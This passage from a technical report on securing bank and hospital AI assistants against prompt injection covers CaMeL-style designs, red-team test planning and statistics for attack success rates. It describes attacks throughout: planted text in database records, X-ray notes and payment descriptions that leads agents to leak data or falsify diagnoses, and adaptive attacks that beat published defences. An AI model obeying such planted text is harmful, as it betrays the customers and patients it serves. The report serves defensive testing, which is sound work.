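In the same reruns, separating the planner from the reader seemed to provide most of the security. Without policies, attacks succeeded in only 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished. In two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for that task, such as a payment when the task is to summarise transactions. The policies matter for the other third, where the plan already includes the kind of action the attacker wants, and a real attacker would concentrate on those cases.

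### Repairs and criticisms

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a set of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used no policies, so the loss came from the planning method. Most failures occurred because the planner had to fix its plan before seeing any data and couldn't add a step later if the data showed that one was needed. In some cases a subordinate agent couldn't find the requested equipment or dates and returned data for something similar, and the program continued. A chart assistant that did this could summarise last year's blood test as this year's.

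Their main finding is that CaMeL can fail when one agent gives work to another, even if every agent runs it. In the experiment, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for a list of job applicants, then put the result into a written instruction to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as a trusted request, including text an attacker had planted in the database, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The repair sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the tags attached. Across five models, average attack success was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the repair. Without CaMeL, the rate varied widely between models: 36 percent for GPT-4.1, 1.5 percent for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the zeros don't show how the models or the repair would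 fare against an attacker who adapts.

Errors in the tags are harder to spot. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter updates a value's tag only on the branch of the program that runs. If a program changes a variable only when a customer's balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, but its tag still marks it as public. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make it count as trusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also concludes, by formal analysis, that tags that follow data but ignore the program's branches don't protect every plan.

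The rival system closes these gaps with an interpreter whose security properties Garby and colleagues proved by computer. It completed 75 percent of the banking runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, and in both the customer had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified.

Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness. CaMeL may detect a forbidden step only after it has carried out the earlier ones. Their extension maps every path the plan could take and checks the map before anything runs. A bank could require, for example, that no path takes a payment's payee or amount from untrusted text. If a path breaks the rule, the planner receives that path as a counterexample and tries again. The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it has to simplify loops.

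An institution that can't rebuild its assistant can add a system that checks tool calls before they run. One such system, Progent, compares every call with a list of permitted calls and arguments. When Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, tested it on a small open model, average attack success fell from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack written specifically against Progent had a success rate of 2.6 percent, although they concede that the attack may have been weak. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 45 to 27 percent.

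### A medical report generator under attack

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated offices and banks. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, used invented patient records to test a redesign on a working medical application that writes reports on hospital visits, including Covid-19 diagnoses.

In the original design, one agent had every tool and all the data, and the application assembled its input on the user's side, where a logged-in user could alter it. The redesign divided the work among four agents, each with a short list of tools and only the data it needed. The server assembled the input, a filter screened requests, and software blocked calls to any tool not on the agent's list. Kearns ran both designs with five small, inexpensive models, generating 800 reports and making 500 attacks.

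| Attack | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Text planted in notes attached to reference X-rays | 31% | 10% |
| Text planted in the free-text fields of the visit record | 42% | 25% |
| User alters the request on its way to the server | 59% | No longer possible |

The attackers' goals matter more than the totals. Attacks that aimed outside the report, by extracting data, misusing tools or replacing the text, succeeded 26 times in 120 attempts against the original design and 3 times against the redesign. None of those three disclosed a patient record, whereas seven attacks on the original design did. But of the 35 attacks that still worked against the redesign, 32 changed the reported Covid-19 result. The redesign hardly helped when the planted text was in the visit record, where 22 of 30 attempts succeeded, compared with 23 before. Two notes that posed as a physician's instruction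 to report a particular probability succeeded against every model in both designs.

An agent can write a false diagnosis without using a forbidden tool, because its task is to write diagnoses. Kearns therefore recommends using ordinary code to copy the image analysis results into the finished report, so that the language model can't change them. Kearns did not test this approach.

The redesign also raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5 to 86.5 percent. Cost per report rose by no more than 20 percent for four of the five models, although every model became slower. So better security doesn't always make an application less useful, at least when the original was poorly built. Kearns wrote and scored all the attacks alone and grouped them by goal only after seeing the results. Kearns also didn't adapt the attacks to the finished defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

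### Where the guarantees stop

Each guarantee depends on a correct policy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that individually permitted data flows can combine to cause harm. For example, a bank might let its assistant copy a balance into a payment description and send one cent to any saved payee. Together, these permissions let a dishonest payee learn the balance. The tags can also be wrong from the start. If a customer pastes a stranger's email into the chat, the system treats the email as part of the trusted request, a gap that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies.

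Controls on actions don't protect a person who reads harmful text, such as a false warning in a banking app or a misleading summary of a patient's chart. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded this problem.

Some tasks require acting on untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that if an outside document specifies the steps, a planner can't choose them without reading the document and so losing its protection. "Pay this invoice" is a milder case, because the planner already knows it must make a payment. But it has to take the payee and the amount from an untrusted file, and no tag on that data can show whether the invoice is genuine.

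The usual safeguard is to ask a person to approve the action, but people get used to saying yes. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine proposes, as the typical weaknesses of such designs. A customer who is asked to approve 300 genuine payments for every false one learns that reading the screen is a waste of time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that reviewing an action is harder through a voice assistant, and that even a careful reviewer can miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters. Approval works best when requests are rare and the person has something to check them against. A bank could skip approval for small payments to established payees and require it for new payees, but it shouldn't assume approval will stop every attack.

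### A bank assistant, rebuilt

An assistant that answers questions about spending and makes payments can be rebuilt to limit what a successful injection can do. The server uses the customer's login to set which account the assistant can access. A planning model receives only the customer's request, and a separate reading model, which has no tools, sorts each transaction into a category from a fixed list. Ordinary code writes the answer from those categories and the bank's own figures. If the customer wants to see a transaction's description, the app shows it as plain text in a box marked as the sender's words. The assistant can pay saved payees up to €200 a day, and payments need approval on the payment system's own screen. Only the customer can add a payee, and this must be done outside the chat.

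| What the attacker wants | After the redesign |
|---|---|
| A payment to a stranger | Impossible through the assistant |
| Another customer's transactions | Impossible |
| The balance, sent out through an image link | Impossible |
| A false warning in the bank's own voice | Impossible, but the customer may believe the sender's words |
| A larger payment to a dishonest saved payee | Possible up to €200 a day, if the customer approves it |
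| Payment of a forged invoice | Possible, if the customer adds the payee |

"Impossible" here assumes that the server, the payment service and the display code work correctly, so testers still have to attack them.

The planted description that cost the bank up to €12 million in the earlier campaign can now do harm only if customers who see it believe it. If one in 200 of those 10,000 customers believed it and each sent €2,000, the loss would be €100,000, though in the EU the customers would usually bear it rather than the bank. The new assistant is also less useful, because it can't discuss what a description means.

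### A chart assistant, rebuilt

The hospital's assistant summarises a patient's chart and any new referral letter. In the rebuilt version, the server opens only the chart the clinician has on screen, and the assistant has no email or web access. Code copies the allergy list and current medicines from the record to the top of the summary, without passing them through a model. A reading model writes the summary of the letter that appears below them, with each statement next to the passage it came from. The assistant can propose a prescription change, but the clinician sees the existing entry beside the proposal and makes the change in the ordinary prescribing system.

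A planted letter can no longer expose the hospital's other 399,999 patients, send anything out, alter a record or remove a recorded allergy from the summary. It can still distort the summary of the letter itself. It can also hide an allergy that appears only in the letter and not in the hospital's list, because showing the source of each statement doesn't reveal what the model left out. The clinician therefore still has to read the letter before prescribing, which reduces the time the assistant saves.

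The hospital can no longer ask which of its patients take a certain drug. It could provide a separate search for that, limited to coded entries such as drug names, with no access to letters or notes. Neither tool protects against a letter with a deliberately false statement, for example that a specialist has ruled out the penicillin allergy. Such a letter contains no instruction to the model and could deceive a clinician who had never used the assistant.

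## Designing the security test

The bank can check the rebuilt assistant's controls with a red-team test, in which testers play the attacker. They have to attack the whole application, because a strict payment service may stop an injection that works on the model. The testers need a copy of the live system with the same prompts, tools, permissions and filters, but with invented customers or patients and no real money.

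### Define failure as an outcome

The assistant's messages don't reliably show whether an attack worked. It may say it has made a payment that the payment service then rejects, or email a patient's records to an outsider and tell the user that nothing is wrong. Testers should decide in advance which outcomes count as failures and how to check for each.

| Failure | How to check |
|---|---|
| Money goes to a payee the customer didn't choose | Read the payment service's ledger |
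| Someone else receives a customer's or patient's data | Give each invented person a unique marker and search outgoing traffic for it |
| A record changes without approval | Compare the database before and after |
| The app shows a false warning in the bank's voice | A person reads the screen against written criteria |
| A summary leaves out an allergy or gives unsafe advice | A clinician compares it with the chart |

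Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built *FinVault*, a financial benchmark, on this principle. It has 31 simulated workflows, such as loan approvals and cross-border transfers, each with a database that the agent can change. To decide whether an attack worked, the benchmark checks the agent's tool calls, the resulting database changes and what the agent wrote.

Testers can't detect misleading advice by checking transaction records, so they have to evaluate the text. In the Gray Swan competition, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action in most scenarios, and a language model assessed whether the agent's final answer concealed it. A hospital could similarly use a model to sort thousands of summaries, but clinicians should still read a sample of those it marks as safe.

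Testers should also record attacks that got only partway. If the model ordered a payment to a stranger and the payment service blocked it, the customer lost nothing, but the bank has learned that it was relying on a single control. Testers should report a separate rate for each kind of failure, because a single overall rate would give a misreported spending total the same weight as a leaked psychiatric history.

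### Cover every channel, and try several attacks on each weakness

The test has to cover every channel through which untrusted text can enter, including easily overlooked ones such as payee names and writing inside medical images. Testers can draw a grid of channels against failures, test the plausible combinations, and list the ones they didn't try. Some planted text takes effect only later, for example when an assistant summarises a message a month after it arrived, so a few tests should run over several sessions.

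FinVault's results show that one attack per combination is too few. Yang and colleagues defined 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations, such as approving a fraudulent application or skipping an authorisation check. They attacked each weakness in eight ways, for a total of 856 attacks on each of ten models.

| Model | Successful attacks, of 856 | Weaknesses exploited at least once, of 107 |
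|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 (6.7%) | 28 (26.17%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 (7.4%) | 22 (20.56%) |
| Qwen3-Max | 428 (50.0%) | 92 (85.98%) |

The lowest figures in the two columns, 6.7 and 20.56 percent, belong to different models, but each model's second figure is higher than its first. The first column shows the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded, and the second shows the percentage of targets breached by at least one of eight attempts. With Haiku, 57 of the 856 attempts succeeded, breaching 28 of the 107 targets. The second column matters more to a bank because an attacker needs only one successful attempt.

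If every attack had been equally likely to succeed, with an independent 6.7 percent chance, the attacks would have exploited more than 40 percent of the weaknesses. They exploited only 26 percent, so the successes were concentrated on certain weaknesses, which a developer can find and repair.

The choice of technique also affects how vulnerable a model appears. Disguising the request in an encoding worked against Sonnet once in 107 attempts, while building up to it gradually over a conversation worked 15 times, so a tester who had tried only encodings would have thought Sonnet almost immune.

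FinVault can't provide a failure rate for a deployed bank assistant. Its attacks arrive as requests from the user, so it is closer to a test of dishonest customers and employees than of instructions a stranger hides in a payment reference. The simulated workflows are simpler than a real bank's systems, and newer models have overtaken the ones tested. Yang and colleagues also wrote all the attacks before the test, which probably makes the models look safer than they were.

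### Let the attacker adapt

The strongest evidence against relying on known attacks comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

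They mainly used programs that propose an attack, try it on the defended model, score how close it came, and use the best attempts to write the next round. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. Three of the defences against prompt injection show how large the difference can be:

| Defence | Known attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
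| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% |

Filters did little better. The adaptive attacks beat three of the four filters more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have stopped genuine notes.

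Testing against a fixed list of attacks overstates security, partly because developers can see the list. They build or train a defence on known attacks and then test it on similar ones. The listed attacks were also written to beat older systems, whereas a criminal will write new ones for the system they are targeting. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-perfect scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

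The pattern persists in 2026 models, at least for jailbreaks. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2 percent of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all the confirmed successes came from attacks that another model rewrote after each refusal, usually within the first two rewrites. AI4I counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different vendors agreed that it was. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand, because automatic judges can be fooled.

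A bank shouldn't read 90 percent as a forecast of what criminals will achieve. Nasr and colleagues gave their programs a lot of computing power and, for attacks on filters, the filter's confidence score, which a bank would never show a customer. They were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. But the human participants had only limited feedback and still beat every defence they faced.

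Each of the 12 defences changed the model, changed its prompt or screened text. None was a payment limit or a database permission, so the results are not evidence that such controls fail.

Known attacks are still worth running first, because they take little effort and an application that fails them isn't ready for skilled testers. The testers must then be free to study each refusal and change their approach.

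### Fix the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts

An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the test plan states what the attacker knew. A stranger may know only that the bank has an assistant. A customer can practise on their own account, and a former employee of the vendor may know the prompts and filters. Tests should assume the attacker has at least a customer's access, because anyone can open an account.

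Giving the testers the design documents as well is safer. MELON, one of the 12 defences, runs a task a second time with a hidden substitute request and looks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. Attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attackers didn't know this design and 95 percent when they did. A defence that depends on secrecy may weaken as soon as someone leaks or guesses the secret. Testers who know the design also don't have to spend much of their time working it out.

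The plan must also fix the number of attempts in advance, or testers can stop whenever the result looks good. Published results show how much this number matters. Many appear in system cards, which are developers' reports on how they tested a new model. According to TechFeed, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 used a new benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic had developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. Earlier figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat.

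| Model | Test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | An earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Controlling a computer screen, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | New Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | New Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

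The last two rows show progress on the same test. The Decoder also gives 15-attempt rates of 2.6 percent for Mythos 5 and 2.8 percent for Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on this benchmark. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and their card also has a section on prompt injection, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A buyer should look up the results for the exact version it plans to use.

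The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who wrote new ones for Opus 5 would probably succeed more than 2 percent of the time, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much more.

Results also depend heavily on the kind of task. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attackers allowed 200 attempts at its screen-controlling agent succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Safeguards helped Opus 4.8 much more when it controlled a web browser, where VentureBeat reports that they cut the success rate per attempt from 31.5 to 0.5 percent. The Decoder reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. A bank that builds its own agent on one of these models should check which of the developer's safeguards it will get.

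Developers' published security scores don't all measure the same thing. In April 2026 OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, or a failure rate of 3.7 percent. According to VentureBeat, that score covered one type of connection and only attacks OpenAI already knew. Anthropic had tested four types of use against an attacker that adapts, so a buyer can't rank the two companies' models by their published numbers.

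These results can help a bank choose a model, but they can't show whether its application is safe. The bank needs its own test plan for that. It might give three testers two weeks, the design documents and their own test accounts, and require at least 2,000 attempts to make the application pay a stranger and 2,000 to make it read another customer's data. How much a clean result would prove depends on those numbers and on how hard the testers tried.

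### Test the ordinary task as well

An assistant that refuses every request would pass any security test. Testers therefore need to run ordinary tasks as well as attacks. They also need to run each attacked task without the attack, or they may mistake the model's usual errors for an attacker's success.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. The 594 attacks added instructions to ignore the tumour, either in the accompanying text or written into an image.

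| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Reka Core missed 41 percent of the cancers even without an attack, so without the first column a reader would wrongly blame the attacks for all of its misses. Some of the writing was too faint or small for a person to notice easily, but it worked about as well as large, clear writing against GPT-4o and Reka Core. Clusmann and colleagues also had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer and look for malicious content, but this failed to protect three of the four models. The most effective remedy was telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to behave ethically, which cut the attacks' success rate from 64.8 to 27.8 percent.

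These percentages don't apply directly to a working radiology department. The models date from 2024 and received single images with a request to describe them. No radiologist looked at the results, though one would probably have objected because the tumours were obvious. Every image contained a cancer, so the study can't show how often an attack would make a model report a tumour that isn't there.

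Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) included a matching control for every attack in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in JAMA Network Open. They simulated patients asking three small commercial models for advice in 12 situations, and ran each situation three times per model with an injection and three times without. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 dialogues with an injection and in 4 of the 108 without. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it in every attacked dialogue, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36. When the patient asked a follow-up question two turns later, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues.

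In the opioid control dialogues, which contained no attack, 10 of 36 follow-up answers gave mildly inappropriate advice. A hospital that saw such an answer in its logs could not assume that an attack had caused it.

Lee and colleagues then tested one situation on three larger models, five times each. They injected text meant to make the model recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The attack succeeded in all five runs with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four of five with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results show that the attack could work against leading models of late 2025, but we can't estimate from fifteen runs of a single situation how often it would work across medicine.

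The 94 percent success rate shows that the small models had almost no resistance of their own once an attacker could change what the patient appeared to ask. It is not the probability that a hospital's assistant will harm a patient, because in both experiments the attacker could alter the patient's message on its way to the model, as a malicious browser extension might. The writer of a referral letter has much less control. The simulation also had no hospital software around the model and no clinician to question the advice.

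Using real patient notes makes a test more realistic, but the test is still limited if the attacker controls the model's instructions, which someone who plants a note does not. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o real patient notes with either normal instructions or malicious ones written by the attacker. The malicious instructions raised its rate of recommending harmful drug combinations from 1 to 61 percent.

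Filters also need to be tested on both attacks and legitimate requests. On FinVault's cases, Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta, caught 61 percent of attacks but also flagged 30 percent of legitimate requests. The older Llama Guard 3 flagged a larger share of legitimate requests (44 percent) than of attacks (37 percent). A bank that measured only blocked attacks would not discover these false alarms until customers complained.

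### Choose more than one kind of tester

An in-house team knows the system and can test every release, but it may share the designers' assumptions and feel pressure to meet the launch date. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself and engaged outsiders for some. An institution should ask a vendor who ran its tests and who could have delayed the launch.

Outside testers bring fresh ideas. Blue41's testers, for example, got past bunq's existing guardrails. But outsiders need time and access to be useful, and a firm that also sells defences has a reason to find problems that its product solves.

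Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts overnight and repeat them after each change to the system, but they miss some attacks that people find. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans because hundreds of them took part, but a bank's assistant will also face multiple attackers.

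A public competition is a cheap way to recruit many testers. Gray Swan's competition offered $40,000 in prizes, or less than $5 for each successful attack. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so a low success rate against one of them may partly reflect who chose it. To run such a contest, a bank would have to build a public copy of its application, which might reveal the design to criminals.

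A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws, often in a live system. It can continue after launch, when the other tests have finished. But participants rarely report their failed attempts, so a bounty can't show how often attacks succeed. A lack of reports may mean only that the reward was too small.

Even a clear claim of a successful attack may need checking. HEAL Security reports that Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Within days of the release, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known tester, announced that he had got past the model's safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of his examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. An institution that receives such a claim should have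 an independent tester try to reproduce the attack before it dismisses the claim or shuts down the service.

For an assistant that can move money or open records, a sensible combination is automated attacks on every release, a pre-approval test by an outside team that has the design documents, and a bug bounty after launch. Financial regulation also requires some banks to commission formal security tests.

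### Retest after every change

The approval should name the exact version of everything the testers attacked: the model, its prompt, the tools and their permissions, the filters and the sources of text. A change to any of these can invalidate the result, just as Bankr's rewrite removed a working safeguard. Even a newer model isn't always safer. On OpenAI's own test of known attacks, GPT-5.5 had a failure rate of 3.7 percent, compared with about 0.2 percent for the earlier GPT-5.4-thinking.

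How much to retest can depend on the change. If the hospital lets its chart assistant read patients' messages, testers can concentrate on that channel and on everything the assistant can reach from it. If a vendor replaces the underlying model, testers should repeat the whole test. Contracts should therefore require vendors to announce model changes early enough for the institution to test them.

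Testers should save every attack that worked and rerun each one several times after a repair, because an attack that fails once may succeed the next time. They should then try to get around the repair, because developers who have seen the saved attacks may block their exact wording without fixing the weakness behind them.

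## What a test with few or no failures proves

Suppose the bank's testers make their 2,000 attempts to get the assistant to pay a stranger, and every attempt fails. The true attack success rate may still be above zero, because a test of that size will more often than not miss a weakness that lets one attempt in 5,000 succeed. But the result makes high rates implausible, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that remains plausible.

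### The rule of three

Call the success rate p, and assume that every attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to find the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

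p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Claim they support with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 2,000 | Below 0.15% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | Below one in a million |

"95 percent confidence" means that if the true rate were 0.1 percent or higher, a test of 3,000 attempts would find at least one successful injection at least 95 percent of the time. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 0.1 percent. That probability would also depend on what the bank had reason to believe before the test. For 99 percent confidence, the test would need about 4,600 attempts.

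The rule also assumes that the testers notice every success. If their check catches only 80 percent of successes, the limit rises to 3/(0.8n), and 3,000 attempts with no detected success support only the claim that the success rate is below 0.125 percent. The correction matters little for payments, which appear in a ledger, but more for misleading medical summaries, which a person or another model has to check.

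### When a few attacks succeed

When some attacks succeed, testers can calculate an exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval. Its upper limit is the attack success rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would be improbable. Only the upper limit matters for an approval decision, so the table again sets that probability at 5 percent.

| Successes in 2,000 attempts | Observed rate | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
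|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.31% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.52% |
| 10 | 0.50% | 0.85% |

A test with one successful attack can support the same claim as a test with none, but it needs more attempts. Supporting a success rate "below 0.1 percent" takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes, 4,700 with one and 6,300 with two.

A two-sided interval also has a lower limit, which is useful for comparing two systems. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten failures in 10,000 samples, an estimated rate of 0.1 percent. The interval runs from 0.048 to 0.18 percent (the paper's footnote misprints the upper limit as 0.018), so even with ten failures, the highest plausible rate is almost four times the lowest.

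Suppose the only success comes at attempt 1,900 and the developers repair the weakness. Deleting that success and reporting 1,999 clean attempts would be misleading, because those attempts tested the old version and a repair can create a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that the only way to gain high confidence in a repair seems to be to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. To apply the rule of three to the repaired version, the developers would therefore have to restart the count of attempts at zero.

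### From one attempt to many

The same reasoning gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts. All k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so that chance is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 0.1 percent, the attacker's chances grow quickly:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

If a bank's testers make 3,000 prompt-injection attempts and none succeeds, the bank still can't rule out a 63 percent chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. At two cents per transfer, those 1,000 attempts would cost €20.

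To be 95 percent confident that an attacker with k attempts has at most a 5 percent chance of succeeding even once, testers need to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.05/k. By the rule of three, that takes roughly 60 × k test attempts with no failures. An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts therefore requires a test of about 60,000, and the earlier campaign of 50,000 transfers would require about three million. It is usually cheaper to limit how often an attacker can try, or what a successful attack can reach.

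### When the attempts are not independent

Both formulas assume independent attempts with a constant chance of success, and attacks on language models satisfy neither condition well. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7 percent of single attempts. At that rate, 100 independent attempts should have produced at least one success 99 percent of the time, but Anthropic reported 63 percent. The successes were probably concentrated on the weaker targets, as in FinVault.

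The same dependence can make a test look much larger than it is. Suppose the 3,000 clean attempts consist of 30 different texts, each run 100 times. If a given text tends to produce the same result on every run, the bank has in effect tested only 30 cases. The rule of three then supports only the claim that fewer than about 10 percent of such texts work.

Most tests fall between these extremes. A common rough correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per text and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With 100 runs per text and a ρ of only 0.1, 3,000 attempts count as about 275 independent attempts, which raises the limit from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. Testers can't estimate ρ from a test with no successes, so they have to assume a value. They would usually learn more from the same budget by using more texts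 with fewer runs each.

The second formula underestimates the risk from an attacker who learns from failed attempts. Suppose someone makes 200 attempts, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, uses the refusals to work out what the model is sensitive to, and finds an approach that works 5 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the next 100 attempts succeeds is then above 99 percent. With a constant 0.1 percent chance per attempt, the formula would have given 26 percent for all 300.

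Littlewood and Strigini note that a test predicts a program's reliability in use only if the test inputs are statistically representative of real ones. Engineers can often get such inputs for ordinary software from records of how people use it, but nobody has a representative sample of next year's attacks. The rule of three therefore gives an upper bound only for the success rate of attacks like those the testers made.

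### Same prompt, different answer

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same injected text can fail 50 times and then succeed. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, February 2026) tested four models on the same 90 prompts about risky subjects, running each prompt three times at first and then up to 100 times. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures fell as the number of answers per prompt rose.

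In the headline comparison, two small models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 in the three-answer test, but their failure rates over 100 answers were 19.5 and 7.8 percent. Broadwater attributes the contrast to shallow testing. That can't be the whole explanation, because extra samples make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Under the study's scoring scheme, the 100-answer results would give Gemma a score of about 0.88, too far below 0.978 to be explained by chance. Some difference in scoring or procedure probably contributed.

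A bank can more safely conclude that the gap between two models depends heavily on how failure is defined. Gemma failed 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS when only harmful answers counted, 11.4 times as often when failures to refuse also counted, and 2.5 times as often when nonsensical answers were added. Broadwater also warns that calculations that assume answers are independent may understate the uncertainty.

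Angell and colleagues collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once, without random sampling. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. A language model graded the answers, and with so many answers, even a very low rate of false alarms could account for some of the 74 percent.

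Their results on rewording are more worrying for testers. Another model rephrased each request in 25 ways that were not designed to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million. One paraphrase raised it to 19 percent. Testers could have run the original wording thousands of times without a failure and still not have discovered this risk.

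These studies used direct requests for harmful content, so their percentages don't apply to text planted in a payment reference. But their findings are a good reason for testers to vary the wording of each test prompt as well as repeat it.

### Forecasting from hundreds of texts to tens of thousands

If every text in a test fails, some may still have come much closer to working than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use those differences to predict what will happen with far more texts. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. Their method has four steps:

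1. For each query in the test, estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate this by collecting many answers. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, they can calculate it directly from the model's word probabilities.
2. Convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
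4. Extend the line to a rarer share. The top one in 100,000, for example, estimates the most dangerous query among 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of a few known distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

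For a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 percent begins at a probability of one in a million and the top 0.1 percent at one in 10,000. Between these points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On a straight line, it falls by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Probability for the most dangerous one | Source |
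|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1.7% | Forecast |

A test that took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

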